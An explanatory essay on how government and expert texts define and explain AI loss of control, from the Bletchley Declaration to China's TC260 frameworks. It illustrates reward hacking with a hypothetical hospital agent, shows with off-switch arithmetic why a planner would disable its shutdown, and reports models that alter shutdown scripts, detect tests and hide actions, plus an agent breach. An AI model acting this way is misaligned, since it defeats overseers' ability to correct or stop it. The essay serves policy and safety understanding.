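# How government policy documents explain the loss of control of AI

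## What loss of control means, and the four causes official texts name

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is much older than the technology. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, refers to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which the mathematician Alan Turing cited the one time he mentioned the subject. Governments and international bodies now list loss of control among the risks of advanced AI in scientific assessments, technical frameworks, laws and political declarations. They describe it in broadly similar ways but differ on how it would happen.

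Official texts differ on what might cause a loss of control. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) that AI might in future "become self-aware" and attempt to seize control from humans. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley warning is about a mismatch between what a machine does and what people meant it to do, which can arise in a system with no inner life. A regulator who took the TC260 warning literally would watch for signs of self-awareness, whereas one who started from Bletchley would check what developers train their models to do. China was among the 28 countries, so the difference is not simply one between China and other countries.

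### How much control has to go, and for how long

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". If thieves steal a model and run it, that is a serious security failure, but on a plain reading it falls outside this definition because the thieves control the model.

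Definitions differ most over whether people could regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the 2025 edition of the International Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an expert statement of research priorities, both described a loss with no clear way to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The phrase "extremely costly" in the 2026 International Report leaves a slight possibility of recovery.

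Whether recovery is ruinously expensive or impossible affects what a government should fund. If recovery is possible, emergency plans, backups and manual fallbacks are worth funding. If it is impossible, only prevention helps. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole response scheme on this distinction, and adds that an unrecoverable loss need not mean extinction, since it might instead leave humanity marginalized indefinitely.

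Neither wording covers smaller failures, such as an agent that wipes a company's database against instructions before an engineer shuts it down. Stix and colleagues would call that a "deviation", meaning harm that people can contain fairly easily. Their next degree is "bounded" loss of control, where the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. The most severe is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as harm can be, such as human extinction. They derived these degrees by plotting twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both, and they warn that the boundaries are inexact. Other industries use the term for much less severe events. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in nuclear regulation it can mean a missing radioactive source.

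People can also lose control passively, when they stop exercising it because they have come to rely on an AI system or because the system is too fast or too complex to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers passive loss as well as scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine human control.

### Four causes

A hospital might buy its supplies through an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools and permissions. There are at least four explanations of how the hospital might lose control of the agent.

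**Self-awareness.** The agent comes to represent itself as separate from the hospital, with a future of its own. When the hospital decides to replace it, the agent treats the decision as a threat and works against it. But knowing that it exists is different from caring whether it continues to exist, and neither is the same as wanting to be in charge. Explaining loss of control by self-awareness therefore requires a further premise about what a self-aware system would pursue, which the Chinese sentence of 2024 does not include.

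**Goal misspecification** is a form of misalignment, which is any mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In this form, the objective itself is wrong. The hospital wants its wards never to run out of supplies, but it cannot easily measure that, so it scores the agent on how few shortages the nurses report. The agent finds that moving the report form to an obscure menu lowers the number of reports, and its score rises while the shelves empty. Researchers call this reward hacking. At this point the hospital can still fix the score, so it only has a faulty product. The fault becomes a loss of control only if the agent can stop people from noticing the problem or changing the objective.

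A system can also be misaligned when its objective was fine. Suppose one supplier always had everything in stock during training. The rule "order from that supplier" would then have earned the same score as "keep the shelves full", and the agent may have learned that rule instead, which nobody would notice until the supplier went bankrupt. A text that cites "misalignment" as a cause could mean either fault. Fixing the hospital's bad score takes a better objective, while fixing the agent's reliance on one supplier takes more varied training.

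**Power-seeking** means that an agent acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its task warrants. Its training might have rewarded influence directly, but the more discussed explanation is that ordinary tasks can give it a reason to seek power. Suppose that completing the month's orders is worth 1 to the agent, nothing else has value, and it will finish unless somebody switches it off, which has probability *p*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A planner that picks the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch unless the objective carries a penalty for tampering larger than *p*. With a one-in-ten chance of interruption, the penalty has to exceed 0.1. Similar reasoning applies to acquiring extra passwords, money or computing power, since each raises the odds of finishing almost any task.

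Unlike that idealised planner, today's language models do not literally compute such sums, and their training also teaches them to follow instructions, which works like the penalty. The arithmetic shows that a harmless goal could lead a system to resist shutdown, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in actual models.

In **gradual disempowerment**, people lose control even though the agent does what they ask and never resists. The hospital first lets the agent suggest orders, then place small ones, and eventually place all of them. The staff who knew the suppliers retire, and the hospital does not replace them. After some years, the managers still have the formal right to overrule the agent, but none of them can tell whether a given order is sensible, and switching the agent off would close the wards within days. Researchers extend this account to economies and governments.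 Of the four causes, this one is the hardest to measure or to assign a date, and Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because of its uncertain nature.

### Self-awareness, consciousness and knowing about the test

The English word "self-aware" is ambiguous, and so is the Chinese term it translates, 自我意识, in which 自我 means "self" and 意识 can mean either "awareness" or "consciousness". TC260 does not define the term. It could equally mean that a system has felt experience or that it has a self-model, which is information inside the system about what it is and what it can do. An engineer could in principle look for a self-model without taking a view on whether the system has feelings.

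Another Chinese body has used the idea even more loosely. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the state-affiliated think tank CAICT separated "alignment resistance" from AI developing self-awareness, and illustrated self-awareness with a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. That is weak evidence of self-awareness, since two programs may switch to a code that people can't read simply because it is quicker. Such a code makes the programs harder to monitor whether or not they are self-aware. The distinction is still useful because it allows for a system that resists correction without being self-aware.

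Consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of control. A chess program defends its king, and nobody thinks it is afraid. The planner in the arithmetic above disables its off switch because that plan scores higher, whether or not the planner experiences anything. People are conscious, and they mostly do what their employers ask. Two years after the "self-aware" sentence, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of unexpected behaviour in which models received a shutdown command and carried on with their task by altering or disabling the shutdown script. The framework explains this without referring to consciousness, saying that a model may break rules to complete a task or goal.

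The same passage describes models that detect an evaluation and then deliberately perform worse or cover up what they have done. Researchers usually put this under "situational awareness", an unfortunate term because the ability requires no sense of self. Test scenarios often have tell-tale features, such as invented company names or an overly convenient temptation, and a model can learn to tell them from ordinary work much as a spam filter learns to recognise spam. This matters a great deal for control because a test that the model can recognise may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. How far current models have this ability is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the available evaluations, calls situational awareness "highly contested" but finds emerging support for reward hacking and strategic deception.

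In a text, "awareness" can mean that an AI has feelings, that it has a model of itself, or that it can detect when it is being tested. Only test detection has been studied in a body of experiments, and experts disagree even about that.

### Why the causes overlap

The four causes can contribute to the same scenario. In the earlier example, an agent's score depends on how few shortages the nurses report. Administrator rights over the reporting system would help it keep that number low, so the badly chosen goal gives it a reason to acquire them. Misspecification and power-seeking are both causes here, at different points in the chain. Drafters with the same scenario in mind may therefore write "seeking power" if they look at the behaviour, or "misalignment" if they look for its origin.

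Gradual disempowerment can also make the other three causes more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions that would all have to hold for loss of control: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Self-awareness, misspecification and power-seeking are theories about propensity. Gradual disempowerment explains how the opportunity arises. For example, a misaligned agent could do lasting harm in a hospital that can no longer buy supplies by hand. The Report links misalignment to a higher likelihood of loss of control, which is a weaker claim than calling it the cause. It also says that experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are, and attributes this to disagreement about all three conditions.

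There are other possible causes besides these four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for scenarios that range from accidental to intentional. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", failures with no wrong goal behind them, and expect these to occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. A law that covers any dangerous malfunction may therefore cover loss of control without explaining how it happens.

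### Five questions to ask of a text

Since drafters enter the chain at different points, and often in half a sentence, it helps to put the same questions to each text:

1. What starts the loss?
2. Does the system act against control, or do people give it up?
3. Is the loss sudden or slow?
4. Can people regain control?
5. What remedy does the text attach?

If a text doesn't address a question, we record the answer as "not stated". If we instead read "loss of control" in a government document and filled in the scenario we already believed, every text would appear to agree with every other.

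The Bletchley Declaration is a good test case because it discusses control so briefly. It says that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It attributes these issues partly to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

The countries, then, say that loss of control starts with misalignment, but they do not specify whether the fault lies in the objective or in what the model learned from it. *CSER's Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that key aspects of alignment remain under-defined, so the vagueness comes partly from the field. The countries attribute misalignment to human ignorance, since nobody can reliably predict what the models will be able to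 do. They do not mention self-awareness or power-seeking.

The declaration says little about who acts. "Unintended" excludes a human plot, and "alignment" implies that the fault lies in the system's behaviour, but the countries attribute no aim to the system and describe no resistance from it. The wording fits a passive loss of control about as well as an active one. The declaration also does not state how quickly control would be lost. Its phrase "rapid and uncertain rate of change" describes AI technology, which could advance quickly while human control eroded slowly. The declaration does not address whether control could be recovered, and warns only in general terms of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

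The remedies are easier to find in the Bletchley Declaration. The countries hold developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, particularly responsible for safety, through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". They encourage transparency about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". They also promise to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, adopt risk-based policies, support a research network and hold further summits. Nearly all of these measures address the fact that nobody fully understands the models, a problem for which study and testing are the obvious remedy. The declaration offers much less on misalignment, with no measure on how developers choose training objectives or on switching a system off. The remedies focus on the lack of understanding, the deeper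 of the two stated causes, perhaps because 28 governments could agree to fund research more easily than they could agree on what alignment requires.

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act repeats the summit's phrase about control and human intent almost word for word and credits it to "international approaches". The law's stated reasoning now includes the phrase, with the same ambiguities.

The weight of such a formula depends on what kind of text it appears in and who wrote it. Scientists write the assessments. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 2026 Report, and more than 100 experts wrote it with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations. A technical framework gives advice that may later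 become binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe how China's internet regulator guided the 2025 version of the Chinese framework, with contributions from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework binds nobody, but they expect China to turn it into binding standards faster than the United States would with comparable guidance. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared the 2026 version to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Legislators write laws, whose articles impose duties. The recitals impose none, but courts and regulators use them to interpret ambiguous articles, as the unofficial guide *Recitals* explains. Governments had to agree on every sentence of a declaration like Bletchley, and its verbs are "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve",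 so a company that ignored it would break no rule.

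## Scientific assessments written for governments

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, a background paper for the delegates at Bletchley, explains loss of control at much greater length than the declaration they agreed. The first part of its explanation is that people hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems until it becomes difficult to take them back, and the second is that AI systems actively seek to increase their own influence. Later texts call the first passive loss of control and the second active loss of control. The two can reinforce each other, since a system that seeks influence will gain it more easily where people have already handed over many decisions.

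Economic and geopolitical incentives drive the handover of control to AI, and no developer has to intend it. Organisations adopt AI systems that make decisions as well as people do, or more cheaply, and the competitive pressure to adopt them grows as the systems improve. Users also overrate these systems, partly through automation bias (a habit of accepting the machine's answer) and partly because they treat software as if it were a person. As production comes to depend on AI, it costs more to put people back in charge. The UK government compared this process to climate change, which many people can see happening but still find difficult to stop.

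According to the same passage, organisations already deploy "misaligned" systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. This is a very broad use of "misaligned". A recommendation algorithm that maximises viewing time arguably has the wrong objective, but a diagnostic tool may just be inaccurate, and nobody has lost the ability to switch the system off in either example. The examples support the more modest claim that people keep using flawed systems when those systems are cheap or better than the alternative.

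For the active route, a system needs both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. A bad actor might supply the disposition by giving a system a self-preservation objective, for instance, and the paper mentions terrorists and people who regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. Otherwise it comes from unintended goals, by an argument in three steps:

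1. Nobody knows how to ensure that a highly advanced system has no unintended goals, and researchers have seen many examples of unintended goal-directed behaviour in the lab.
2. Many possible unintended goals would be easier to reach if people had less control.
3. A system that consistently acts to advance its goals might therefore reduce human control without anyone telling it to.

This is the same argument as the off-switch arithmetic in the previous section, put into words, with power-seeking as a consequence of misalignment. The third step is the least secure because it assumes a consistency that a future system may not have. The UK government reported that some researchers doubt anyone can judge how plausible such scenarios are, while others think they are the default result of the current course of AI development.

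Almost all the evidence in 2023 was about capability. In one online study, 1,500 participants wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model, and afterwards reported agreeing with its opinion considerably more often. A user of a companion chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". No system could copy itself and persist online, though agents could do some of the tasks involved. The government concluded that these abilities were not enough to pose significant risks. They are also not evidence about disposition, since a model can be persuasive without tending to use persuasion against the people in charge of it.

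The paper proposes few remedies beyond further research, a shared understanding of the risks and international coordination. It warns that developers may lack the economic incentive to build good enough guardrails. The UK government states on the landing page that the paper "does not represent government policy".

### The International Report and its editions

The governments that met at Bletchley also started a recurring scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The definition of loss of control has changed between reports, as have the conditions attached to it.

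The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems need not be catastrophic, a point that later discussion tends to omit. If a mediocre model copied itself across badly secured servers and sent spam, and nobody could delete every copy, the loss of control would be permanent, but it would be a nuisance on the scale of a computer virus.

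The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as "hypothetical future scenarios" in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". It adds that the scenarios vary in severity and that some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The 2026 definition, as reproduced in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, drops the words "hypothetical future" and changes "no clear path" to a requirement that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. That paper reads the new wording as restricting the term to catastrophic and existential risks. By the Interim Report's reasoning, this does not follow, because control of the spam-sending model would be impossible to regain without the result being a catastrophe. Although the 2026 definition omits "hypothetical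 future", the same chapter states that "Current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks".

The conditions for loss of control changed more than the definition did. In 2025, the first condition was that future systems would need capabilities, well beyond those of the time, that let them undermine human control. The second was that some systems would have to use those capabilities, which might happen because somebody designed them to or because technical problems produced unintended behaviour. Both conditions describe active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control. They do not cover cases such as a hospital losing control because its staff have forgotten how to order supplies without AI.

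The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds deployment as a separate condition and divides it into three features of the environment. Criticality is the importance of the systems that an AI system interacts with, such as an energy grid or a cloud platform. Access means the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions it is allowed to take, such as running code, moving money or opening accounts. An AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while a customer service chatbot does not.

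A hospital or a regulator can change this third condition without solving any research problem, by not letting an agent open accounts. But the Report warns that limits on permissions and access can be costly and slow to develop, and that deployers who expect a lasting advantage from early adoption may cut back on them. An economic motive is therefore part of the 2026 account, as it was in the UK government's handover story, but here it explains how a dangerous system gets the opportunity to escape control. The Report lists loss of control under "malfunctions", beside reliability, and discusses how reliance on AI affects people's own judgement in a separate chapter on human autonomy, under "systemic risks".

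The 2026 edition also defines misalignment broadly. In a sentence quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, it describes misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". By this definition, a system that does exactly what its developer wants can still be misaligned if the developer wants something that society does not. Since the training worked as the developer intended, better training would not fix this kind of misalignment.

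According to the Interim Report, sceptics who doubted that loss of control was likely argued that there had been little progress towards the types of AI that others feared. On the other side, the report cited a statement by several hundred AI researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but noted that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control. The report also cautioned that expert opinion cannot replace research. By 2025, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition still reports wide disagreement.

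Estimates can easily vary this much when an outcome requires three conditions to hold together. Suppose one expert gives each condition a 50% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and the conditions are independent. Multiplying the chances gives 12.5% for the first expert and 0.1% for the second, so a fivefold difference on each condition becomes a 125-fold difference in the result. These numbers are only an illustration, and independence is doubtful because people are likely to give the most capable systems the widest access. If the conditions tend to occur together, their joint probability is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

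The 2025 International AI Safety Report described "modest advancement" towards control-undermining capabilities since May 2024. The 2026 report found that such capabilities had improved in testing environments, including the ability to automate AI research. It also cited growing experimental evidence of deception, including models that distinguish tests from real use, exploit loopholes in tests, and learn to hide their plans for doing so. The 2026 report nevertheless concluded that the evidence was still insufficient to determine whether current capabilities and propensities would scale up into a loss of control. It also could not specify the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous enough to warrant mandatory mitigation.

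The 2026 chapter surveys research on three kinds of safeguard:

- Some work goes at the root causes of misalignment. Researchers vary the training environment, study how a system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, and try to build AI that predicts without acting as an agent, which could then serve as a check on agents.
- Other work tries to catch misalignment early, by examining a model's internal components, by using some AI systems to oversee others, and by training systems to stay responsive to human oversight.
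- A third line takes it that a system may be misaligned and tries to contain it. Developers can monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, strengthen safeguards against attempts to undermine them, or prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is unlikely to subvert its controls.

Neither varied training nor containment does much about a badly chosen score.

The assessment makes no policy recommendations, but it gives policymakers a fairly definite agenda by describing decisions they face, including how to support evaluation and mitigation research and whether to set rules on the access and permissions of AI systems. Restricting AI in critical environments may forfeit some of its benefits, while allowing broad deployment may raise the risk of losing control if safeguards prove inadequate.

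### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

A research agenda can be more direct about what to do, since it only has to set out what scientists should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April and already covered loss-of-control risk assessment separately from dangerous capabilities and propensities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

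The 2025 agenda covered risk assessment, development and control. The main structural change in the 2026 agenda is that societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and response to incidents, became a separate fourth area, because the growth in misuse and malfunction incidents showed that prevention was not enough. This fits a little awkwardly with the agenda's definition of loss of control as having no clear path back, although incident response can still help while a failure is contained.

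The 2026 section on loss of control covers the passive and active routes. In the active route, AI systems act "in pursuit of their own goals". Assessors are supposed to examine capabilities (evading oversight, persuading people, earning or seizing money and computing power, conducting cyberattacks, and doing AI research) and propensities (how often and why systems use those capabilities). The section considers current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but cites experiments in which systems used the limited capabilities they had, for example to avoid being replaced.

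The contributors acknowledge that assessing this risk is "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They propose measuring precursors one at a time, such as whether an agent can replicate itself, whether it resists shutdown, and whether it can improve its own scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory). Each result applies to a particular model, scaffold, task and budget. If an agent copies itself to another machine in a laboratory, that is evidence about self-replication, and the contributors warn against reading it as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

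They also describe a cause that fits neither route well: people may deliberately release highly autonomous agents. They write that projects called Conway and Moltbook show that existing agents can act with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Such an agent might be perfectly aligned with whoever released it, if that person wanted an agent that nobody controls. It is uncertain how far the comparison with an invasive species holds, because an agent that pays for its own server still depends on a company that can cut it off. The comparison fits much better if the agent can also break into other people's machines, so the contributors want continuous study of models with advanced hacking abilities. The last cause they discuss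 is systemic change, in which AI systems gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence.

Several of the research priorities address models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. The priorities therefore include evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and secure access so that outsiders can run them. They also include clear red lines for capabilities and propensities that undermine control, and written reasoning from models that stays honest enough for people to monitor.

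Another group of priorities concerns AI developers, who increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Their staff may then struggle to understand or verify the oversight system, which would be a passive loss of control among the people who know most about the risk. The proposed remedies are methods for checking that the supervising AI is trustworthy, the use of non-agentic AI as a guardrail, and measures of how far a company has automated its research, so that outside authorities know when an internal system has crossed a regulatory threshold.

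A companion report on agents sets out ten principles of risk management, including least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), interruptibility and human oversight. These closely match the deployment condition in the 2026 International Report. The Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document" and puts research on AI policy outside its scope. It still says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If that is right, part of the problem is that companies do not use existing methods, which more technical research will not fix.

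### The UN panel's first brief

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts with Bengio as one of its co-chairs. The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September 2026 as an advance unedited version. It is built around a single case from that summer, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

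*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or stop an autonomous AI system. Unlike the International Report's definition, this one leaves out recovery, so an episode that engineers end after some weeks could count. Under the International Report's wording, it would count only if ending it were ruinously expensive. The wider definition makes it easier to learn from real cases, but it puts contained breaches and permanent disempowerment under one name. The Panel addresses this by separating what the incident shows from where the same mechanisms might lead in more capable agents.

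Bengio named three conditions in the release: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". The 2026 International Report lists nearly the same conditions, but it has a propensity to use capabilities harmfully in place of a misaligned goal. Testers can measure a propensity by counting instances of a behaviour, but they have to infer the misaligned goal that explains it. Bengio's claim that all three conditions came together "in a real system, not a laboratory" is therefore stronger than a report that agents behaved badly.

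The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces the goal to training. Its summary of the brief refers to reward hacking and to reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its score. The hospital agent that hid the report form was reward hacking, and it would have been tampering if it had edited the tally of reports. According to the release, agents trained by today's methods may acquire their own goals, break safety instructions they have understood, and hide what they have done. No other text in this group blames developers' training methods so directly. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it says this uncertainty is no reason to think that AI systems will stay controllable. It adds that having stopped this activity does not prove people could stop more capable agents.

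In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate and environmental oversight. They say the brief emphasizes abstract risks and sidelines corporate liability, a tried and tested tool, which makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery in need of "computational fixes". They also question the choice of case and the Panel's transparency.

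The press release partly answers the critics. In it, the Panel wrote that the default interpretation and immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Companies also control the environment, which is Bengio's third condition. The approaches that the Panel reviews come from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and they include incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which are hardly computational fixes. But the critics are right about the emphasis, because the Panel calls the training problem the "more insidious and grave concern". If the main fault was careless isolation of the agents, existing duties of care and the threat of damages might be mostly sufficient. If training produces agents that plan around safeguards, a company could follow every established security practice and still fail to contain them.

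Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, similarly said that the borrowed practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. She wants assurance for the whole system, meaning the AI and everything around it. The Panel presents all of this as options for decision-makers, not as recommendations. Shared incident reporting is probably the best-supported option, because AI failures can cross company and national borders and, as the Panel observes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

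### Whose view the assessments give

Governments commissioned or convened all of this work, but none of it states a government's position. The disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further than the British one, stating that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of its Chair, any individual writer, or the governments that supported it. The advisory panel of national nominees gave only technical feedback and could not veto statements about loss of control, because the writing team had full discretion over the content. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus took part in their individual capacities. The UN panel has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

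These assessments are good evidence of what a large and mixed group of experts will accept as a fair account. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the Singapore document, as did staff of the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. The document treats loss of control as a serious research problem and concedes that the field is mostly prediction.

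Three assessments explain loss of control by capability, propensity and opportunity, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they share contributors and largely reflect one school of thought. Bengio chairs the International Report, sits on the Singapore steering committee and co-chairs the UN panel. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the lead writers of the 2026 Singapore document, also worked on the 2026 International Report. The Singapore document draws on the International Report for its priorities and cites it for the judgement that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control.

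A country's participation in an assessment is an even poorer guide to its government's views. The countries that the 2026 Report lists as nominating advisers include China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Two researchers from CAICT, the Chinese state-affiliated think tank, contributed to the Singapore document of 2026. Chinese experts have helped shape an account that explains loss of control by AI's capabilities and propensities, while China's own standards committee warned that AI might "become self-aware".

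## China's AI safety governance frameworks, 2024 to 2026

TC260, the Chinese standards committee behind the "self-aware" warning, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. Each version lists the risks of AI, technical measures against them, and further measures for governments and companies. The warning is a single sentence in the first version. TC260 rewrote that sentence in 2025, and in 2026 it added an account that does not rely on awareness to explain how models already get around the people in charge of them.

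### The sentence of 2024

In the English text of version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 warned that AI might acquire external resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. This warning comes last of three under "ethical risks", after discrimination and upheaval in the traditional social order, and the danger is described in its heading as "in the future". According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the first time China had included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in an AI safety framework.

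The Chinese text differs from TC260's own English version in two ways. In a direct translation by China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, "it is not ruled out" that AI can do the first four things "and bring the risk of seeking to compete with humans for control". Saying that something cannot be ruled out is a weaker claim than saying that there is a risk of it. The Chinese grammar also makes the contest for control a result of the other four things, whereas TC260's English lists seizing control as a fifth thing AI might do.

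The Chinese text is probably more reliable than the official English translation, which is loose. In version 1.0, "become self-aware" appears ungrammatically in a list of "-ing" verbs. On the contents page of version 3.0, one Chinese term is translated as "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another.

On the Chinese reading, self-awareness is one of four developments that together lead to a contest for control. TC260 does not explain whether all four have to happen, or whether any causes another. Self-awareness comes third, after acquiring resources and self-replication, which is weak evidence that TC260 did not think it caused the others. The other three can also happen without it. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks for decades, and the planner in the off-switch arithmetic would collect passwords because they raise its expected score. At most, then,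 the sentence presents self-awareness as a contributing cause. It also lists power-seeking, but it gives no reason why an AI would seek power and does not mention goals or training.

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the security research centre CISS at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese literature on AI. It distinguished two dimensions of the word's ordinary meaning. In the first, a thing stops operating according to its rules or to what people want, and in the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A lift that fails to stop at its floor is out of control in the first sense even if an engineer can still cut the power.

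TC260 also uses "loss of control" for problems other than machines taking over. In version 1.0, it refers to loss of control "caused by improper use or external attacks" in systems for finance, energy and transport. In version 2.0, it warns of loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain it. The number of times the phrase appears therefore overstates the committee's concern about machines taking over.

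Version 1.0 offers little protection against the scenario it describes. Its technical measures are grouped under the same headings as its risks, with two under "ethical risks". The first is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which clearly addresses a different risk on the list. The second is to equip AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure and public health, with efficient emergency management and control measures.

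Only the second could apply to an AI that competes for control, and it fits badly because it depends on where people use a system rather than on what the system can do. An AI that manages a hospital's oxygen supply would need emergency controls, while a far more capable model in a research laboratory would need none. A system that had copied itself elsewhere would also be out of reach of the emergency controls at its original site.

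Some other measures in version 1.0 would help more, but TC260 attached them to other problems. It wants developers to make AI easier to explain and to keep systems from offering services beyond a preset scope. In a passage mostly about preventing abuse, it also calls for registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold. Registration would at least let a regulator identify the systems powerful enough to worry about. The technical measures include no tests for whether a model can replicate itself or is self-aware.

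### A sudden leap in version 2.0

The preface to version 2.0 describes the previous year's AI breakthroughs as "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. These breakthroughs included models that reason at length before answering and small, efficient models that anyone can download. The sentence on control uses similar wording. In China Daily's translation, TC260 could no longer rule out sudden, "beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", in which AI acquires resources, replicates itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, and so comes to compete with humanity for control.

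The new clause makes the scenario begin with a sudden leap in capability, whereas the 2024 sentence began only with the fast development of AI technologies in general. The Straits Times also places the leap "before" the AI acquires resources and seeks power. Self-awareness becomes one possible result of the leap, which moves it further from being the root cause.

A leap in intelligence still does not explain why an AI would seek control. In the International AI Safety Report's terms, TC260 named a source of capability and assumed that the propensity would come with it. A chess program that suddenly became a thousand times better would win more games, but it would need some further reason to start acquiring servers. One possible reason is that more capable systems are better at recognizing that extra resources help with almost any task, but TC260 did not make that argument in the sentence.

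The word "sudden" affects which remedy is suitable. Testing works best when capabilities grow slowly enough for testers to notice, because results from one model then help predict what the next can do. If capabilities can jump without warning, earlier tests are a poor guide and safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

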